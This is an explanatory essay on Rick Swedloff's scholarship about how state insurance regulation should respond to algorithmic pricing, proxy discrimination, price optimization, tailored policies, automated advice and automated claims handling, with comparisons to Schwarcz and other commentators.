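# Rick Swedloff on regulating algorithmic insurance

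## State insurance regulation and Swedloff's early work on big data

Rick Swedloff is a professor at Rutgers Law School who writes about insurance law, regulation and access to the liability system. He clerked for two federal judges and litigated at the law firm Dechert before he began teaching. He later became vice dean at Rutgers and co-director of its Center for Risk and Responsibility.

In algorithmic insurance, learning algorithms trained on large data sets help set prices, choose coverage, advise buyers or handle claims. *The New Regulatory Imperative for Insurance* (Swedloff 2020) argues that American consumer protections assume insurers use older methods. A regulator who forbids insurers to price by race, or who asks them why a trait leads to more losses, assumes that a person chose the traits used to set prices. An algorithm working through thousands of data points can find a combination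 of permitted facts that closely tracks race, and nobody can give an honest causal explanation of the resulting price. Swedloff finds similar gaps where insurers tailor policies to individuals, replace agents with software and automate the investigation of claims. He concludes that regulators must reconsider why the state regulates insurance before they decide how to do it now.

Neither Rick Swedloff's publication list on the Rutgers Law School website nor the CV the school posts for him includes a work titled "Regulating Algorithmic Insurance", so the relevant text is his 2020 article in the Boston College Law Review. The closest match to the title is the phrase "regulate algorithmic insurance" in a short piece he wrote in 2019 for ProMarket, a competition-policy blog.

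### Why states regulate insurance

In the United States, the states do most of the regulating of insurance because Congress left it to them in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. The industry took in $1.22 trillion in net premiums in 2018 and employed 2.7 million people. Swedloff points out that much else depends on insurance. Banks lend to home buyers on affordable terms because insurance protects the house that secures the loan, and most victims of car accidents would collect nothing if drivers carried no coverage.

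The market does not supply this well on its own. A buyer pays today for a promise that the insurer may not have to keep for years, and can hardly judge beforehand whether the company invests prudently or pays claims fairly. The insurer knows much more about how often losses happen and how courts read its contracts. But insurers cannot learn everything about an applicant, which leads to adverse selection, or watch a customer's conduct afterwards, which leads to moral hazard.

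Adverse selection is the tendency of high-risk people to buy insurance while low-risk people stay out. If life insurers may not ask about genetic disorders, for example, they have to charge everyone more to cover early deaths they cannot predict, and some healthy people may decide the policy is no longer worth the price. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss, as when a homeowner with full fire coverage doesn't install smoke detectors. Insurers address both problems with risk classification, sorting policyholders into groups by expected loss and pricing each group accordingly. Lower prices attract low-risk people, and a discount for smoke detectors gives the homeowner a reason to install them. How much adverse selection occurs in practice is an open question. Swedloff cites work by David Hemenway and Peter Siegelman suggesting that in some markets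 cautious people, who are good risks, are more eager to buy insurance.

Other reasons for regulation have less to do with information. People misjudge risks and save too little for old age, which is part of the case for Social Security and Medicare. Floods, wildfires and pandemics hit many policyholders at once, so private insurers struggle to spread the cost. Some drivers are so risky that they could never afford a premium that reflected their risk. Many states therefore run residual pools, in which insurers must share the profits and losses from customers no insurer would take voluntarily. These aims conflict. A state that wants prices to match risk and also wants nearly everyone insured will at some point have to make low-risk people pay for high-risk ones.

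### Rules on prices

Most states require that insurance rates not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". A rate is excessive if premiums and investment income together exceed what the insurer needs for expected losses, expenses and a reasonable profit. It is inadequate if it cannot cover the claims the insurer should expect.

Most newcomers misunderstand the third term. Rates are unfairly discriminatory when the differences between them do not match differences in expected losses and expenses. This need not involve a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or religion, that a law bars insurers from using in pricing. If two drivers each cost an insurer $800 a year in expected claims and expenses, charging one $900 and the other $1,200 is unfair discrimination whoever they are. If the second driver's expected cost is instead $1,100, the higher price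 is lawful under this rule, even if nearly everyone in that driver's risk class belongs to one racial group.

The rule grew out of a period when regional groups of fire insurers pooled their claims data and suggested rates to their members, which lawmakers feared would work like a trust. Swedloff doubts that this justification still holds for excessive and discriminatory rates. He cites the law professor Daniel Schwarcz, who argues that insurers now compete on price and that this competition achieves what the regulation was meant to do. Regulating inadequate rates is still justified, because an insurer that undercuts its rivals may run out of money to pay claims.

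Separate laws protect particular groups, but these laws are patchy. Some states forbid insurers to price consumer policies by race, religion or national origin, and some extend the ban to gender, age or sexual orientation for certain kinds of insurance. Some bar health insurers from collecting genetic information, but far fewer restrict its use in life or disability insurance. Ronen Avraham, Kyle Logue and Schwarcz compiled the laws of fifty-one jurisdictions for a 2014 article in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal. They traced much of this variation to how well a trait predicts losses, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how illicit people consider discrimination on that trait to be.

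Swedloff calls the bans "fairly weak". They typically stop an insurer only from using the forbidden trait itself as a variable in its calculations. They do not necessarily cover proxies, which are permitted variables that stand in for prohibited ones, as a zip code can for race. They also do not usually cover disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected group produces worse results for that group, whatever the insurer intended. Federal law adds only limited protection. The Affordable Care Act restricts health insurers to a short list of pricing factors that includes age and tobacco use but not gender, and in 2013 the federal housing department interpreted its rule on discriminatory effects in housing to cover homeowners insurance. No comparable federal rule covered life or auto insurance.

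### Rules on policies, agents and claims

In form review, a regulator checks the wording and minimum content of policies. Many states require life insurance policies to say that the insurer cannot contest them after two years. Some require a homeowners policy to pay an innocent spouse when the other spouse burns the house down. The review is light, and Swedloff concedes that it may survive partly out of habit, since an insurer ought to be able to win customers by writing clearly. His better argument for the review is that buyers may never be able to compare policy language. An insurer could then trim its coverage, cut its price and drive better policies off the market without its customers noticing.

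Agents and brokers must hold a license and keep up their training. Courts also hold them to a limited professional duty of care. In most states, an agent has no duty to tell a customer that the coverage on offer is inadequate, even if the customer asks for "full coverage."

Market conduct regulation covers how insurers advertise and sell policies and how they pay claims. Insurers can profit from delaying payment because they earn investment income on the money while they hold it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common standards, has drafted model laws against misrepresenting a policy's benefits and against refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. State agencies can require insurers to report how often and how quickly they pay, but the agencies do not publish the figures. Swedloff considers enforcement largely ineffective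 because violations are hard to prove and the fines are trivial for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in premiums.

Several bodies share this work. Legislatures enact the bans and decide which coverage people must buy, such as liability insurance for drivers. Commissioners and their agencies review rates and forms, license agents and check that companies can pay claims. Courts decide what a policy means, often interpreting an unclear clause against the insurer that wrote it. One ruling can change the coverage of everyone whose policy uses the same words. The NAIC's model laws and regulations take effect only in states that adopt them.

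### The 2014 article

Swedloff first wrote at length about how new data would affect these arrangements in a paper that came out of a University of Connecticut conference in April 2014, when insurers had been slow to adopt the technology. *Risk Classification's Big Data (R)evolution* (Swedloff, 2014) deals only with pricing. As the pun in the title suggests, he argues that big data is a natural next step for insurers, who have always looked for facts that predict losses, but that regulators may need a revolution to keep up. He uses "big data" to mean the use of complex algorithms on messy and varied material, such as search histories, phone records and readings from sensors in cars, more than the size of the data sets.

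Swedloff acknowledges that classifying risks more finely has benefits. An insurer that does so can offer lower prices to low-risk customers, which may bring in people who would otherwise have gone uninsured. It can also attract good customers from competitors, who are left with a costlier pool. Low-risk people stop subsidizing others, which many would consider fair. Swedloff also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the data contain no major errors and that the correlations reflect real differences in risk, so the harms he goes on to describe would follow from accurate pricing.

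Swedloff grants much less on moral hazard. A higher price can make people more careful only if they know which fact raised it, can change that fact, and would suffer fewer losses if they did. He imagines an insurer discovering that fans of vampire fiction behave more riskily. Charging them extra would prevent no accidents, because giving up the novels would not make anyone safer. He thinks most correlations that an algorithm finds in online behavior will be of this kind.

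The first problem Swedloff names is waste. Spending on classification benefits society when it brings new people into insurance, but not when it only moves good customers from one company to another. Even then, no company can safely stop while its rivals continue. People may also avoid useful knowledge, for example by turning down a genetic test because a life insurer could use the result. Swedloff treats the size of this waste as an empirical question and mostly leaves it to the industry to sort out.

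Swedloff is more worried about weaker risk spreading. When insurers sort people into finer classes, the lucky share less of the losses of the unlucky, and the burden may fall on a protected group even if no one intended it. In his example, an insurer's algorithm links a higher risk of some disease to internet searches for the time of sundown, which observant Jews may make more often than others. Openly charging a racial or religious group more insults its members and feeds stereotypes. He concedes that these two harms largely disappear if the algorithm hides who pays more and why, leaving only the extra cost. Whether that cost is unfair depends on whether one thinks insurance exists to price each person's risk or to spread misfortune across society.

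The concession is weaker than it looks, because secrecy spares a group the stigma only as long as nobody compares prices across groups, and Swedloff asks regulators to compare them. He acknowledges another drawback of secrecy: a person whom the system has wrongly placed in a high-risk class may never find out why, or how to correct it. Siegelman, writing in the same issue of the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal, doubted the premise of perfect prediction, which he thought "pretty far-fetched", and expected that more information might create markets for risks that people could not previously insure.

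Swedloff's third concern is privacy. An insurer barred from asking about sexual orientation could find it on a social media page or infer it from other facts. In 2014 he supported the point about inference with the well-known story that the retailer Target had used shopping habits to work out which customers were pregnant. By 2020 he was calling the story apocryphal, but he still held that insurers had enough data to make the concern real.

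In 2014, Swedloff wanted regulators to examine the prices a system produces, find out which groups pay more, and judge disparate impact instead of intent. He did not say that every disparity should be illegal. Each state would have to decide, for each kind of insurance, whether the point was to spread risk; a state that decided otherwise "need not worry". To protect privacy, he proposed audits of the data sets, the source code and the programmers' notes, as well as hearings for people who believed an insurer had gathered or used improper information about them. Regulators would need more staff, expertise, legal powers and information to do all this. The article sets no threshold for how large a price gap should count, and Swedloff acknowledged that legislators might not care to act, given how few states had banned even open discrimination by race.

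### John Hancock and tracked behavior

By 2018 Swedloff's work extended beyond pricing. His Rutgers Law School CV lists two talks from that year, one on artificial intelligence and the future of insurance regulation and another titled "AI as Insurance Deregulator". In his article for ProMarket, Swedloff writes that on September 19, 2018, John Hancock, one of the country's oldest life insurers, stopped offering policies priced by traditional facts such as age, gender and health history. He says it replaced them with policies priced through wearable devices, smartphone apps and websites that track a customer's exercise, diet, smoking and drinking. Customers who exercise or prove that they bought healthy food earn discounts and gift cards.

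Unlike a taste for vampire novels, tracked behavior is something customers know the company is measuring. They can often change it and may well live longer if they do, so it largely meets the conditions under which Swedloff had said price can reduce moral hazard. This is the insurers' best case, but Swedloff objects on other grounds. The company learns more about its customers' daily lives than any application form would have told it. People with no spare time to exercise, or no shop nearby that sells fresh food, will pay more. And a customer who has spent years proving to be a good risk may find it hard to leave, because John Hancock owns the record of those years and a competitor cannot see it.

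## How Swedloff would regulate algorithmic pricing

In January 2019, the New York Department of Financial Services sent life insurers a letter about algorithms and external consumer data, meaning information about a person from outside the application and the insurer's own records. The department's investigation of the industry had found insurers using community-level figures on deaths, addiction and smoking, along with data on credit, education, homeownership and court cases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). The department told insurers to keep race, color, creed, national origin, sexual orientation, past lawful travel and status as a victim of domestic violence out of their pricing. They also had to explain why some customers paid more than others. Insurers bore the burden of proof, as the law firm Locke Lord (2019) noted. A company could use an outside source only if it could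 establish for itself that no prohibited trait came in with the data and that its pricing rules were not unfairly discriminatory.

Swedloff reads the letter as little more than an instruction to obey existing law and be open about it, and he thinks neither demand will work on a learning algorithm. His ProMarket article goes further, saying that regulators "fundamentally misunderstand the technology involved". That is too harsh, because the department knew about proxies. Faegre Baker Daniels' client note *New York Takes the Lead on Insurers' Use of Big Data* reports the department's view that external data had a strong potential to mask prohibited discrimination. The weakness is in what the department asked insurers to prove, since a company could show that no prohibited trait entered its calculations and still charge one group far more than another.

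### Combinations of permitted facts

Traditional pricing starts with a person guessing which facts matter. A homeowners insurer might pick the age of the house, its building materials and its distance from a fire station, then check those guesses against past losses. A regulator can read the list and strike out race, and then zip code. A learning algorithm can work through thousands of facts without anyone guessing first, including tweets and shopping habits, and adjust the weight on each until its predictions improve.

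Swedloff expects that an algorithm denied the obvious proxies for a prohibited trait will find others, often combinations of facts that someone reading the full list of variables would not notice. He concedes that traditional statistics can produce the same result. The risk is greater with AI because it uses many more variables, which insurers do not necessarily disclose.

An invented example, which is not Swedloff's, shows how this can happen. Two groups have 100 members each, and an insurer knows which of two features, A and B, each person has. The insurer adds $100 to the bill of everyone who has both features or neither.

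| | Both A and B | Neither | Only A | Only B | Average surcharge per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | $80 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | $20 |

In each group, 50 people have A and 50 have B, so neither variable on its own indicates which group a customer belongs to. Yet 80 people in group 1 pay the surcharge, compared with only 20 in group 2. A regulator who tested each variable separately for a link to the group would approve both. The regulator could find the gap by comparing the groups' average bills, but would need a record of who belongs to which group.

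### Explanations for higher prices

Swedloff imagines that early death correlates with a person's number of Twitter followers. Someone could explain this by supposing that people who tweet a lot gain followers and exercise less. That explanation is plausible but invented after the fact, and Swedloff doubts that having one makes the price any fairer. He argues that when an insurer uses thousands of variables, any causal explanation it gives will be a rationalization of this kind.

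Tools for explaining models address only part of this complaint. One common method uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It assigns each fact the model used a share of the difference between a customer's price and the average price. In the example above, the average surcharge across both groups is $50, so a person with both features pays $50 more than average. The method would attribute $25 to A and $25 to B. The arithmetic is exact, and the result could help a customer find an error in the record, but it would not show that group 1 pays four times as much as group 2, or why people with matching features have more losses. Swedloff had already acknowledged in ProMarket that one can find out which characteristics a model uses, but he objects to treating them as causes.

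A state could also require insurers to use a model small enough for a person to examine, an option Swedloff's pricing proposals do not consider. Insurers do not have to use thousands of variables. A smaller model might be less accurate, and combinations of a few variables could still act as proxies, as A and B do.

### Judging what each group pays

In 2014, Swedloff asked regulators to examine prices by group. His 2020 article proposes that regulators get this information by enabling insurers to collect data on race and pricing. Regulators should then publish the data so that outside researchers can check whether protected groups pay more. Swedloff writes that whether a gap matters depends on the kind of insurance, the possible causal explanation and the social importance of the coverage.

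Swedloff starts with life insurance. If a state banned pricing by age and an algorithm still charged older people more based on other facts, he would find this defensible. Older people are more likely to die during the policy period, and the coverage mainly protects against lost earnings, which matter less to people who have had longer to save.

Homeowners insurance is a harder case. An insurer may charge more in high-crime areas, where most residents may be people of color. The higher price spares owners elsewhere from paying for the extra thefts, and it might encourage community policing. But the crime may have historical causes, residents may be unable to afford to move, and homeowners insurance makes mortgages affordable. Swedloff presents both arguments without choosing between them.

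Without the Affordable Care Act, women in their twenties and thirties might pay much more for health insurance because pregnancy and childbirth are expensive. Swedloff considers that unreasonable, since men are also involved in having children and society values children. The cause of the higher cost is as clear here as it is with old age, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because of his view about who ought to bear the cost. He assigns no weights to his three considerations and admits that regulators have no easy rules to follow, so two careful commissioners could apply the considerations to the homeowners example and disagree.

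Swedloff dismisses the causal explanations New York demanded but counts causal explanations as a factor in his own test. These positions are consistent up to a point. New York wanted insurers to account for prices that a model had built from a mass of variables. Swedloff's test calls for an explanation of why a known group has higher losses, which a doctor or an actuary can often give without examining the model. The difficulty comes when the published data show a gap that nobody expected, because the regulator then has only stories like the one about Twitter. Swedloff writes that it seems fair to prohibit pricing on correlations with no obvious causal explanation, so the lack of one would count against the insurer. Applied strictly, that view would rule out many of the correlations that only an algorithm would find, but his proposals do not include such a ban.

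### Objections to the test

Insurers and some commentators reply that disparate impact analysis is incompatible with pricing by risk, because ignoring a fact that predicts claims makes low-risk customers pay for high-risk ones. Swedloff's test answers much of this objection because it can approve an accurate price that burdens a group, as it does with age. Schwarcz (2020), in *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*, adds that some pricing factors are valuable to insurers mainly because they identify people who will not shop around. Accuracy about risk cannot justify using those factors, and even where a factor does predict risk, the insurer may have a less harmful alternative.

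Schwarcz also identifies proxies more exactly, limiting proxy discrimination to cases where a fact is useful to the insurer because it correlates with a suspect trait. Poor credit history, for example, may predict higher costs because it identifies people with low incomes, who may be more likely to claim for losses only a little above their deductible. In that case, credit history is a proxy for income. An analyst can test whether a fact is a proxy by checking whether it still predicts the number or size of claims after controlling for the trait.

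To see how the check works with the two invented groups, suppose every member of group 1 costs the insurer $600 a year and every member of group 2 costs $500, whatever their features. If people with matching features cost $580 on average and everyone else costs $520, a model built without data on group membership will use the match to predict cost. Within either group, however, the match doesn't predict cost. An analyst with data on group membership could discover this without a causal explanation. Regulators in Colorado and New York later took up such testing, which weakens Swedloff's suggestion that combinations of variables may be "impenetrable" but strengthens his case for collecting data on group membership.

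Schwarcz's test is easier for an insurer to pass. If local crime rates predict theft claims among homeowners of every race, he would treat their use as legitimate. A regulator following Swedloff could still object because owning a home matters so much. Schwarcz would also let private parties sue, while Swedloff relies on regulators to judge.

Neither test can begin without data on race. Schwarcz would have each insurer publish the premium, claims payments and coverage for every transaction, along with the customer's zip code, income and membership in protected groups. His model is the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, under which lenders report similar information about borrowers. There are serious objections. An insurer that records its customers' race could misuse it. Customers may refuse to answer, and the comparison will be misleading if those who refuse differ from those who don't. Data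 brokers might also be able to identify policyholders from detailed records, even with names removed. Swedloff worries about data brokers in the same article but does not explain how to publish the data safely. Regulators could release summaries instead of individual records and keep the race data away from the people who build pricing models.

Helveston (2016), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Big Data*, proposes a stronger remedy that depends less on measuring disparities. For insurance sold to individuals, he favors limits on profiling consumers and community rating, which requires an insurer to charge everyone in a broad pool the same or nearly the same price. These measures would protect groups that a regulator never thought to examine. But low-risk customers would pay more, and where coverage is optional, some would drop it.

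### Brokered, inferred and tracked data

Insurers used to learn about applicants mostly from the application, because background checks were expensive. Now they can buy health records, online transactions, search queries, phone locations and the titles of books stored on cloud servers. They can also use such data to infer facts they aren't allowed to ask about. For example, buying a book about a genetic disorder, or liking the Facebook page of a foundation that fights it, may suggest that a person is at risk. Swedloff concludes that insurers could get around privacy laws without meaning to, since many of those laws only forbid certain questions.

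Swedloff does not settle what the law should forbid. A ban on buying particular kinds of data would not prevent inference from other kinds, and a ban on inference would require someone to inspect what a model has learned. In 2014 he proposed audits and hearings. In his 2020 discussion of privacy, he says only that regulators must consider whether to limit these practices and how much.

Tracking devices also raise the question of who owns the data. The auto insurer Metromile charges by the mile and requires customers to keep a telematics device plugged into the car. The device reports distance, speed, acceleration and location. Swedloff asks whether a good driver may take that record to a competitor and demand a lower price, and whether a bad driver may stop the old insurer from sharing it. If the insurer owns the record, good drivers will find it as hard to switch as John Hancock's healthy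 customers do, and the insurer can overcharge them.

Giving drivers both rights would help some of them more than others. Once good drivers routinely bring their records to a new insurer, it will suspect anyone who arrives without one. Swedloff notes that insurers may treat all these applicants as bad risks because they cannot tell people who never used a device from people with something to hide. A right to withhold the record would then be worth little unless the state also barred insurers from penalizing applicants without one. Swedloff leaves open who should own the records and asks only that regulators begin to think about it.

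### Charging what the customer will pay

All of the practices above at least aim to match price to risk. In price discrimination, which insurers call price optimization, an insurer charges people of equal risk different prices according to how much they are willing to pay. Swedloff describes two drivers who are equally likely to have an accident and have been with the same company for ten years. Driver A has never complained about the price, while Driver B compares prices, calls to complain and threatens to leave, so the insurer may charge B less. Swedloff cites a National Public Radio report that the prices charged to two such drivers can differ by as much as 30%.

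This should not last in a competitive market, because A could switch to a cheaper company. But many people don't switch. Swedloff cites a Consumer Reports survey in which only 9% of homeowners had changed insurers in the previous three years. Some may value their insurer, while others dread comparing policies. If a competitive price is $1,000 and a customer would pay $1,300 before leaving, an insurer that can detect that limit can take the extra $300, which economists call consumer surplus. Swedloff accepts that this need not be inefficient if the customer truly prefers to stay, but it still moves money from customers to insurers.

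State regulators had already taken a position. In the NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), a task force recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage, apart from temporary differences while an insurer phases in new rates. The task force considered four grounds for adjusting prices inconsistent with the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates:

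- how strongly customers react to a price change
- how likely they are to shop around
- an individual customer's likelihood of staying
- how likely they are to ask questions or complain

Driver B's discount would fail on nearly every count. Maryland acted first against price optimization, in October 2014, and by May 2016 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had issued notices banning or limiting it. Swedloff wrote in 2020 that the NAIC was still considering whether to give guidance, although its full membership had adopted the paper in April 2016. The paper does not bind any state, and it acknowledges that regulators had received few filings that disclosed price optimization. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, a company that sells pricing software, 45% of large insurers said they used some form of it.

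In ratebook optimization, unlike in the case of the two drivers, an insurer adjusts the factors in its general price list, so people with the same listed characteristics still pay the same price. The NAIC paper describes pricing at the level of the individual policy as more common in retail and in other countries. Swedloff's fear that insurers will capture most of the consumer surplus is therefore more a warning about what they could do than a description of American practice in 2015. But charging the same price for the same risk profile protects consumers less than it seems to, because the paper defines a risk profile by the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. An insurer that added a variable for loyalty could claim that A and B had different profiles, which is why the list of forbidden grounds matters.

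The evidence on who loses is mixed. Consumer groups told the task force that poor and minority customers would suffer because they shop around less. In a poll by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, 68% of people earning under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought auto insurance, against 61% of those earning over $100,000. The Insurance Research Council asked about the previous year and found instead that 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped around, against 26% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. It also found that black respondents were the most likely to have shopped around and Hispanic respondents the least.

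Swedloff makes a qualified case for limits. He warns regulators against policing excessive and discriminatory rates merely because they always have, and he acknowledges that airlines and cable companies charge different customers different prices with little interference. He thinks insurance is different because people can hardly own a home or drive without it, and because it also protects lenders and accident victims. Insurers have years of records on how each customer reacts to price increases, too. He concludes that there "might" be a continuing justification for a ban.

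Schwarcz would abolish the rules on excessive and unfairly discriminatory rates because he thinks competition already serves their purpose. He argues that regulators spend a great deal of time reviewing algorithms they lack the expertise to audit, and that the review discourages useful innovation. But he says that pricing aimed at customers who do not shop around appears to be relatively common in some auto and homeowners markets. He would allow lawsuits over this pricing when it falls more heavily on a protected group, so a customer charged more than someone in the same group would have no claim.

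Brian Shearer, a former official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, disputes the premise that competition keeps prices down. In *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026), he calculates that property and casualty insurers paid out an average of 72.7% of premiums in claims from 2014 to 2024, compared with about 80% from 1980 to 2000. He estimates the resulting overcharge at more than $100 billion a year and blames competition, which he says drives up spending on agents' commissions and advertising. His estimate assumes that 80% is the right level, and an industry-wide average cannot show whether loyal customers pay more than equally risky ones who shop around. Still, his analysis gives regulators a reason to doubt that having many insurers in a market is enough to protect driver A.

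## How Swedloff would regulate policies, automated advice and claims

### Policies tailored to one person

Shopping around helps only if people can tell what each policy covers, and Swedloff expects AI to make that harder. His case study is Sherpa, a British company that promised insurance built around each customer's life. It advertised an AI called "The Brain" that would assess a person's risks and recommend the right amount of protection. It also promised to use smartphone data to turn coverage on and off. In theory, a customer could pay for auto insurance only while driving and have travel insurance start automatically when a vacation began.

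Swedloff doubts much of the marketing. Sherpa was an intermediary, not an insurer. It charged a monthly fee to gather a customer's ordinary policies from other companies into one account, but it could not yet turn coverage on or off automatically. Swedloff treats it as a warning of what others might build. Coverager now lists Sherpa, founded in 2016, as inactive.

Form review keeps required coverage in a policy and makes policies similar enough to compare. When wording is standard, courts have often interpreted a clause before a customer needs to rely on it. Swedloff fears that a startup could avoid review by writing each customer a different policy, then drop protections to cut the price. He adds that courts might read unfamiliar wording more narrowly. That last fear is doubtful, because courts often interpret unclear wording against insurers. Some protections would survive anyway, since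 a state can require coverage by statute whatever the policy says.

Gaps that no rule forbids are harder to regulate. Suppose a regulator approves 20 optional clauses, and an algorithm decides which ones each customer gets. The algorithm can produce more than a million policies, and some will leave a particular family without the coverage it most needs. Customers are unlikely to find the gap until they have a loss, perhaps years later. Nobody can read all the policies, which is a good reason to adopt Swedloff's proposal that regulators learn to evaluate the algorithm that matches people to coverage. He accepts that regulators may not bother with bicycle theft coverage or extended warranties, but thinks they must step in where an algorithm narrows coverage for homes, lives or driving.

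### Automated advice

Insurers and brokers also use software to recommend policies. When Swedloff wrote, the insurer Lemonade advertised a bot named Maya that would "craft the perfect insurance for you". A full system first sorts policyholders into categories and works out which coverage suits each category. It then asks an applicant enough questions to choose a category. For example, it might find that wealthy, cautious people need a certain type and amount of coverage, and recommend that coverage to any applicant who fits the description. Most of the bots that companies advertised at the time performed only the second step, much like the online questionnaires insurers had used for years.

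Swedloff writes that software faced nothing like the licensing and training rules for human agents, so nobody checked whether its advice was good at first or stayed good as policies and laws changed. Lawsuits would not solve this problem, because agents owe customers advice about adequate coverage only in a special relationship, which might come from long service to a client or an agreement to work on a particular coverage question. Companies can design their software to avoid creating such a relationship, and promising the "best" coverage isn't enough to create one. Courts might one day treat bad software as a defective product, as they might a self-driving car, but they would still need a way to judge its advice.

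He therefore wants regulators to do four things:

- examine how the software matches customers to policies, and the order in which it leads them through their choices
- make sure companies update the software regularly
- require outside advisers to disclose how they earn their money
- consider how companies protect the information customers enter

The demand for review draws on Baker and Dellaert's *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*. Dellaert, Baker and Johnson later proposed a more exact test in *Regulating Robo Advice for Consumers*, under which a firm would have to show that the strength of its guidance matches the accuracy of its predictions. Software that reliably predicts which deductible suits a customer might then select one in advance, while less reliable software would have to show several options side by side.

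In *Regulating Robo-Advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Schwarcz, Baker and Logue would require a license for advisers that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. They would also impose duties of care and loyalty on all automated advisers. Schwarcz told the Risky Science Podcast that generative AI is very good at tailoring persuasion to each person, so a company could use it to sell whatever pays the highest commission. He thinks simple rules can already identify what most ordinary consumers need.

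In the same interview, he said that most consumers neither read nor understand disclosures. That is a serious objection to Swedloff's demand about pay, unless a regulator also reads the disclosures and acts on them. A duty of loyalty would protect customers who never read the disclosures, and it would not require a special relationship, which companies can design their software to avoid.

### Mistakes on an application

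In post-claim underwriting, an insurer waits until a customer makes a claim, then checks the application for mistakes that would let it cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. Courts once allowed this for any false statement, however trivial. Under the rule most states now follow, an insurer can cancel over an honest mistake only if the mistake was material and the insurer relied on it. A mistake is material if a reasonable insurer would have used the correct fact in deciding whether to sell the policy, or on what terms. The insurer relied on the mistake if that particular insurer, knowing the correct fact, would have refused to sell the policy or sold it on substantially different terms. If the correct answer would have raised a $2,000 premium by only $100, the insurer can't cancel the policy.

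Swedloff imagines a man named Bernard, known to his friends as Bud, who absentmindedly gives his name as Bud when he applies for homeowners insurance. The insurer's algorithm links the name Bernard to higher losses, so the insurer would have charged him substantially more had he given his real name. Neither he nor the company could have guessed that his first name mattered, yet the mistake appears to be material and the insurer relied on it. A court could say that no reasonable insurer would care about a first name, but Swedloff expects that argument to fail once most insurers price with algorithms, because courts will ask only whether using an algorithm was reasonable and accept whatever correlations it finds.

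In his other example, an applicant answers a question about pets incorrectly. A homeowners insurer has an obvious reason to ask about a pit bull, which might bite someone. But suppose an algorithm finds that pit bull owners also take worse care of their property, so more visitors slip and fall. The insurer might then refuse to pay for a fall that had nothing to do with the dog.

If any answer could affect the price, applicants would again have to guarantee everything they write. Swedloff wants courts to change the standard to prevent this, but he doesn't propose new wording. A court could ask whether an ordinary applicant would have known the fact mattered. That would protect Bernard, but not the dog owner unless the court also required a connection between the mistake and the loss.

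Both examples depend on one fact greatly changing the price. An algorithm with thousands of variables may give each little weight, in which case a wrong first name would rarely make a substantial difference. Applicants would be in more danger if courts let insurers add several small mistakes together.

### Investigating and paying claims

Insurers have good reason to automate their search for fraud, which by their own estimate costs them $30 billion a year. The law professor Jay Feinman, whom Swedloff cites, considers such figures self-serving. Software can compare a new claim with past ones, or search social media for someone who reports a serious injury and then posts about vigorous exercise. If the software is more accurate than older methods, it will also clear honest people whom an investigator would have suspected. Swedloff accepts these benefits, but points out that insurers may find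 it worthwhile to carry out more investigations when each one is cheaper.

The numbers in this example are the author's, not Swedloff's. Suppose a customer claims $5,000 and there is a 2% chance that the claim is fraudulent. If an investigation would always expose fraud, it would save the insurer $100 on average, before costs. A manual investigation that costs $300 is not worth it, but an automated one that costs $20 is, even if lawsuits over delay add an expected $30. The insurer gains an average of $50 per claim, although 98 of every 100 claimants it investigates are honest. For claims of this size, automated investigation is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 1%, compared with 6% for manual investigation.

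At 5% a year, an insurer that holds $5,000 for another 30 days earns about $21 in investment income, enough to pay for the automated investigation. But Swedloff's argument doesn't depend on insurers wanting that income, because an insurer that only wanted to catch fraud would still have a reason to make a larger number of honest people wait.

How long claimants wait depends on what happens after the software flags a claim, since a check that takes a few seconds harms nobody. Automation can also get people paid sooner. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, Schwarcz (2026) cites Lemonade's report that about 55% of its claim approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

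Swedloff finds it more insidious that software might learn to underpay. An insurer could tell a learning system to pay the lowest reasonable amount, and to treat complaints, lawsuits and lost customers as signs that an offer was too low. If a customer accepts an offer without complaint, the system offers a little less to the next person with a similar loss. But people may accept a low offer because they don't know what their loss was worth, or because the shortfall is too small to fight over. If disputing an offer costs most people $400 in time and trouble, the system could learn to pay $4,600 for losses worth $5,000, without anyone at the company deciding to cheat customers.

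Regulators often find problems in claims handling through complaints, and a system like this would learn to avoid complaints. Swedloff suggests publishing the payment figures that insurers already report to state agencies, so outside researchers can look for problems. The figures would help them find delays but would reveal less about underpayment, because a quick payment of $4,600 on a $5,000 loss would look like good service. Researchers would also need to know what the losses were worth, perhaps from independent appraisals of a random sample of claims.

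### Evidence since 2020

Swedloff was predicting how delay and underpayment could arise, not reporting that they had. In *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) summarize NAIC surveys in which 80% of auto insurers in 2021 and 60% of homeowners insurers in 2023 were using, planning to use or exploring AI in claims, but these figures don't show how claimants fared.

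A lawsuit against State Farm more closely matches the prediction about delay. A homeowner named Huskey said the company repeatedly put off assessing hail damage to her house, made her provide more information and declined to pay part of her claim. According to NPR Illinois (2022), her lawyers relied on a New York University survey of more than 800 State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. The suit alleges that State Farm was 39% more likely to ask Black homeowners for more information. State Farm said the suit did not reflect its values.

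Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that a federal judge dismissed some of the claims in September 2023 but let the case continue, finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly connected State Farm's policy to the racial disparities. If the allegations are true, the burden of extra questions falls unequally, but that doesn't show that cheaper investigation led State Farm to question more people overall.

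In health insurance, the best-known cases involve too little investigation. Schwarcz describes a report by the news organization ProPublica that doctors at Cigna approved large batches of denials without opening patients' files. The company denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months, and its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna used simple software that flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment codes, not a learning algorithm.

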